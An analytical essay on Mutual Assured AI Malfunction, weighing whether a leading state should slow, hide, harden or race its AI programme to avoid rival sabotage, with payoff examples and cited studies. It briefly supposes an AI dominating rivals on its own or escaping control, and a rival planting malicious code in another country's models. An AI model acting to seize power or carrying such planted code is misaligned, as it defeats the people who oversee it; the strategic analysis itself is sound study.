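A government that feared another country's AI could go much further than a competing company could, even bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to threaten such attacks. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, they expect rival states to sabotage its projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a leading state has good reason not to appear close to superintelligence.

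### Why rivals might attack

A state with far better AI than its rivals could design new weapons faster, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Such a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close.

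Rivals would feel threatened whether or not the leader kept control of its AI, because either the leader or the AI itself could dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises would help, since Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would therefore want to stop the leader's project before it succeeded, and they have the means. Data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. An attacker could begin by secretly corrupting a model's training and escalate to missile strikes.

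Under MAIM, the target is whichever state seems about to break away, which may not be the leader. A leader that advances slowly and openly might be left alone, while a follower that starts a reckless recursion might be attacked. In Münster's promotion model, by contrast, even a slight favorite attracts the most sabotage.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, that China would then attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a 70 percent chance of being true and each of the others 60 percent if the earlier ones hold, which makes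 about 25 percent for all three. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how moderate doubt about each claim can produce serious doubt about the whole argument.

A simple comparison captures the rival's decision. It gains from attacking if

p × s × L > K

where p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will leave it at the leader's mercy, s is the chance that an attack would stop the project, L is what the rival would otherwise lose, and K is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Suppose L is 100, K is 20 and s is 50 percent. The rival then attacks if it puts p above 40 percent. The table starts from a p of 60 percent and shows how the leader could change the rival's mind.

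| What the leader does | What changes | Rival's expected gain | Rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races openly | Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Slows down, or hides its progress | p falls to 30% | 15 | 20 |
| Disperses and hardens its projects | s falls to 25% | 15 | 20 |
| Threatens retaliation | K doubles | 30 | 40 |
| Finishes before the rival can react | s falls to zero | 0 | 20 |

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival could doubt that AI can give a country such overwhelming power at all, that the United States is on track to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The rival's p is the chance that all three are true. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, p is 51 percent and the rival in the example attacks. At 70 percent each, p is 34 percent and it doesn't. A modest change in beliefs may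 therefore prevent an attack, and a state that plays down its progress is trying to change only the second belief.

### What a rival can see

A leader gains nothing by slowing down if its rivals can't tell that it has. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often couldn't. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to monitor, but a better algorithm can bring a sudden advance without many new chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough may also happen faster than spies can report it, and in the United States they would have to watch at least a dozen companies working on the most advanced models. Spying is risky too, because information about a rival's progress can help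 the spy's country catch up.

A rival with poor information might see a country stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might overlook a new type of model and find out too late that it has lost. Even people with inside access struggle to measure progress, as METR found at Anthropic.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think a recursion would take months or years, giving rivals time to notice it, and that a threat can work without a precise red line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

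The reply is a better defense of MAIM as a policy than as a reason for a leader to slow down. If a well-informed rival would attack a racing leader 70 percent of the time and a slow one 10 percent of the time, slowing down cuts the risk of attack by 60 percentage points. If a poorly informed rival would attack a racing leader 50 percent of the time and a slow one 35 percent of the time, slowing down cuts the risk by only 15 points, and the leader may decide that the reduction isn't worth the lost progress.

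Experts disagree about how to reduce confusion over how close each competitor is to artificial general intelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long period when nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security.

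### Slowing down or hiding

In Gürtler and Münster's two-round contest, a contestant did better by staying level with two tied rivals than by taking a small lead over them, and better still by getting beyond their reach. Slowing down resembles staying level only if the rival also slows down or remains behind. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that halts its own program loses essentially what it would lose if a rival destroyed the program.

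Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and rivals would stop the project nine times in ten. Racing is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the leader races. If a failed bid also did 20 worth of damage to the leader, the expected damage would be 18, racing would be worth −8, and the leader would give up. It would also slow down if both sides could develop AI gradually and share the benefits, provided its share was worth more than 10. Threatening sabotage is therefore much more effective when rivals also offer such a deal than when they only demand that the leader stop.

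Delaney thinks such a deal is possible because if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow both sides, with neither building superintelligence because the other would derail the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats could help even against a state determined to race, by pushing it toward less dangerous methods and making it spend money on protection.

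A leader may also slow down without fearing attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two states in which winning can do a state more harm than good. The leader's advantage may let it pause, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two companies and think it might also apply to the United States and China. Their model contains no sabotage. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, and both face a risk of disaster once the better of the two AIs exceeds what safety research can handle. If the effective risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

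Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a company's progress becomes visible. A company that secretly resumes work while its rival pauses can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes it harder to keep both to a slow pace. Secrecy that protects a state from sabotage may therefore make a joint slowdown impossible.

Delaney suggests that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. AI Frontiers suggests that China might also hide its progress, by spreading false information to make the United States think Chinese AI was less advanced than it was. Such deception would make MAIM less stable, but it would be rational for a state that wanted both to avoid sabotage and to win.

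Hiding progress is riskier for a leader whose visible progress is too small to provoke an attack. In the example, rivals attack if p is above 40 percent. A leader whose visible progress puts p at 35 percent is safe if it stays open, but the discovery of a secret project could raise p past that threshold and bring on an attack. A leader whose visible progress puts p at 60 percent will be attacked anyway, so it loses little if rivals discover that it is hiding something.

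The United States would also find it hard to hide its AI progress. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that in July the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. A government's hackers could presumably do more. Harjas worries mainly about theft, because a rival that stole a superhuman AI researcher would wipe out the American lead, and concludes that American companies should not push ahead until they are secure.

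The chance to steal American AI work also gives China a reason not to attack it. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets the United States do the expensive early work, steals the results and tries to make better use of them. Under that strategy, sabotage would destroy something China wanted to copy.

### Hardening or opening up

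A leading state that cannot hide its AI projects can make them harder to destroy. Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American and Chinese AI are already hard to destroy, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr proposes dispersing, concealing and defending the facilities to make attacks even less promising. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, to discourage attacks without disrupting American progress.

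In the contest model, better defenses shorten the lead a contestant needs to be safe. If defenses stopped one of the two rivals' attacks, a leader would be safe two steps ahead instead of three.

But defenses take time and money that could have gone into research, and Mueller warns that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. China might also plant malicious code in American models, or claim that it had. If the United States believed the claim, it could not trust its own AI for military purposes, even if the claim were false.

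Stronger defenses can also make an attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if hackers and saboteurs could not reach AI projects, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the threat of sabotage requires a narrow range of security, with projects secure enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology but open enough for other governments to monitor and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

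Inspections could let a leader show that it was not making a bid for dominance. As with the workers in Ishida's model, though, strength is easier to prove than weakness. Inspectors can confirm what a known data center is doing but can't easily prove that no secret one exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the last stage, when one side may try to break out, less stable. It suggests sharing the prize to reduce the temptation to break out.

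Patell and Guest consider a leader that keeps its lead but persuades others that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival. The United States could make public promises, for example, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI models behave. But an aggressive government could do the same until it was powerful enough to break its word, and a sincere government may be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but easier if they had realistic doubts. A leader that plays down its progress therefore also needs to do less to reassure its rivals.

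### Sprinting beyond reach

The leader could also try to reach superintelligence before a rival attacks. Mazarr argues that a state able to do this could in effect veto its rival's threat. This corresponds to getting beyond reach in the contest model.

A sprint works only if the leader finishes before a rival can attack. Suppose a rival needs four months to detect a recursion, decide what to do and attack. A leader that needs three months would succeed, but one that needs twelve would fail unless it could keep the project secret for more than the first eight. A leader planning a sprint therefore has a particularly strong reason to hide its progress, and rivals who know this have a reason to attack before they are sure a sprint is under way.

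It may be impossible, however, for any state to get beyond its rivals' reach. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could make a country confident that it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The enemy could use decoys, keep its control systems off any network, or deliver bombs by ship instead of by missile. If Fearon is right, a country with the best AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. The leading state would then gain less by speeding up its AI development, and its nuclear-armed rivals would have less to fear.

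Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country complete control. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment that leaves China at a profound strategic disadvantage. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now. But Mueller emphasizes that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe, and a belief that American dominance was approaching could be dangerous even if it was false.

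### Two powers or several

If the United States and China are the only serious contestants, Gürtler and Münster's main result does not apply, because in their model two players sabotage each other whoever is ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China as two players. In its simplest game, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better to sabotage the other whatever the other does, so neither can protect itself through restraint.

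Yet even a single rival can make a leader hold back if, as in Ishida's model, the rival attacks only when the leader looks strong. MAIM works the same way if sabotage is worthwhile only against a rival that poses a special threat.

Whether a leading state has reason to play down its AI progress depends on the type of sabotage it faces. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would require very little investment. Rival governments might try these regardless of who was ahead, so slowing down would probably not prevent them. Missile strikes could start a war, so a government would probably save them for a rival that seemed about to break away. A leader might therefore avoid missile strikes by holding back.

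Other countries could bring the contest closer to the three-player model. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In the contest model, a player who can no longer win has no reason to attack anyone. Russia would have one if it mainly wanted to stop any other country from winning, but then it might attack China as readily as the United States. America's allies could also fear an AI that escaped control, but fearing this is very different from sabotaging an American project.

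A third country adds much to the danger only if one attacker is not enough, as in Gürtler and Münster's contest. In the example where p is 60 percent, however, one attack stops the project half the time, and a second, independent attack would raise this to three quarters. If China attacked, Russia would gain only 15 by joining in, at a cost of 20, so each would rather let the other take the risk. A leader might therefore be safer with two enemies that each wait for the other to attack than with one that knows it must act alone. If American AI is as dispersed as Mazarr believes, a second attacker would matter more, because neither could do enough damage alone.

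### When the leader hampers the follower

In the clearest recent case of one state holding back another's AI, the leader held back the follower rather than the other way around. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

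The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. After a year, a company that began six months behind would be a year behind if it released half as often and each release brought as much progress as before. The forecast covers only one company under the harshest version of the rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule has slowed Chinese AI as a whole.

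The rule counts as sabotage, as defined here, if the United States adopted it to stay ahead, since it lowers a rival's output and costs American chipmakers sales. A government might also want such a rule only to limit the Chinese military's access to advanced AI, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two motives apart. Either way, with only two main contestants, the leader can hamper only the follower. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states might go to war to secure AI's benefits for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival.

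A larger lead may put the United States out of China's reach sooner, but it may also convince China that it is running out of time. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a joint slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten restrictions that would throttle Chinese AI.

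China could respond to US chip export controls by hiding its progress or by displaying it. If its companies manage well without American chips, visible success might bring tighter rules, but it might also persuade Washington that the rules are useless.

### What governments say about their own AI

Governments have mostly advertised their AI ambitions. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that in 2017 Vladimir Putin said the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. CNAS (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, on "a duty to promote American technological leadership". A state can announce a goal while hiding its progress, but one that feared attack as the front-runner would have reason to avoid announcing the goal at all.

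After 1989, Deng Xiaoping advised China to keep a low profile in foreign affairs, in a phrase often translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". Some Chinese scholars object that this translation makes ordinary modesty sound like a plot. The American scholar Rush Doshi argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the policy was a deliberate strategy for a time when China was much weaker than the United States, and that Chinese leaders moved away from it after the 2008 financial crisis. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong wrote in 2014 that Xi Jinping had replaced it with "striving for achievement". The maxim is weak evidence about AI because it concerned foreign policy in general, and China set its AI goal for 2030 during the later, more assertive period.

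Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, which lets foreigners study them. DeepSeek's success surprised American officials, but the company had itself published the model. But according to AI Frontiers, foreign spies would find Chinese laboratories much harder to penetrate than American ones. China may therefore be better able to hide its most advanced work, and if it succeeded, outsiders would have no evidence of it.

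Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military power that advanced AI could bring if its rival already feels insecure. But the American government has little control over how powerful AI is made to sound, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to promote it to investors. Rivals may not distinguish between the government and these companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

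Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That announcement may have shaped Chinese views of American strength as much as any official statement could. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish research that AI speeds up from fully autonomous research, which they think would justify sabotage, but a worried government might not make the same distinction.

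A state that held back out of fear would be unlikely to admit it. Delaney notes that the United States could give in to Chinese threats while saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.
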